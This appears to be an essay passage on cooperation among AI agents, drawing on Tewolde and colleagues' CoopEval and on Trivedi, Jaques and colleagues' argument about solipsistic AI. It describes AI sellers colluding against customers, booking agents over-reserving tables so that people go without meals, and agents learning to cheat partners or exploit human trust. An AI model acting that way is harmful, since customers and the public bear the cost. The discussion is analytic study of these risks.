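The argument is weakest for collusion, because the victims aren't part of the deal. Suppose two sellers can sign a contract not to undercut each other, which earns each seller 2 more and costs their customers 6. This contract solves a prisoner's dilemma for the sellers, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could help agents collude in this way. Prosocial sellers might sign it too. If "total welfare" covers only the sellers, the contract raises it by 4, so caring about each other makes them more willing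 to sign. If it also covers the customers, the contract lowers it by 2, and a seller with λ above 1 refuses. Designers of prosocial agents therefore have to decide whose welfare counts.

Leaving social skills out of training may also be dangerous. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly train AI systems as if the rest of the world were a fixed environment. When such a system starts work, people, institutions and other AI systems respond to it, so the patterns it learned to exploit stop holding. They imagine booking agents in 2027 that reserve tables they may not need, to be sure their users get one. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get a meal, although every system has done what its designers asked.

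Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a more capable system might fail to predict these responses, because a new system can create situations for which there are no past data, and others may change their behaviour once they know the system is predicting it. They also argue that people may reject a decision they had no say in, even if the prediction behind it was right. They see cooperation as a process in which those affected keep settling on good arrangements together, which a system can't do alone.

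Some of this follows from how Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation. If cooperating requires taking part in such a process, a system that treats others as fixed objects is uncooperative almost by definition. Tewolde and colleagues' results also challenge the strong version of the claim. Their models weren't designed for these games, yet selection among the models led to nearly full cooperation once they had contracts or mediators. But the games had fixed rules and known payoffs, while Trivedi and colleagues worry about settings where both keep changing.

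They also argue that competition alone will weed out uncooperative systems only if identifiable partners deal with each other repeatedly and have some way to punish cheats, conditions that AI agents often lack. The *CoopEval* results are consistent with this, since selection made behaviour slightly worse when there was no mechanism.

Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test systems against partners that adapt. Such tests would expose agents that succeed only if others never react, but training against these partners could also teach agents to exploit them better. Much would depend on whether the partners can remember being cheated or warn each other, because a selfish agent will learn to cheat strangers who can do neither. Training agents alone wouldn't prevent them from learning to cheat either, because language models already learn from text how people win trust and what people will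 tolerate.
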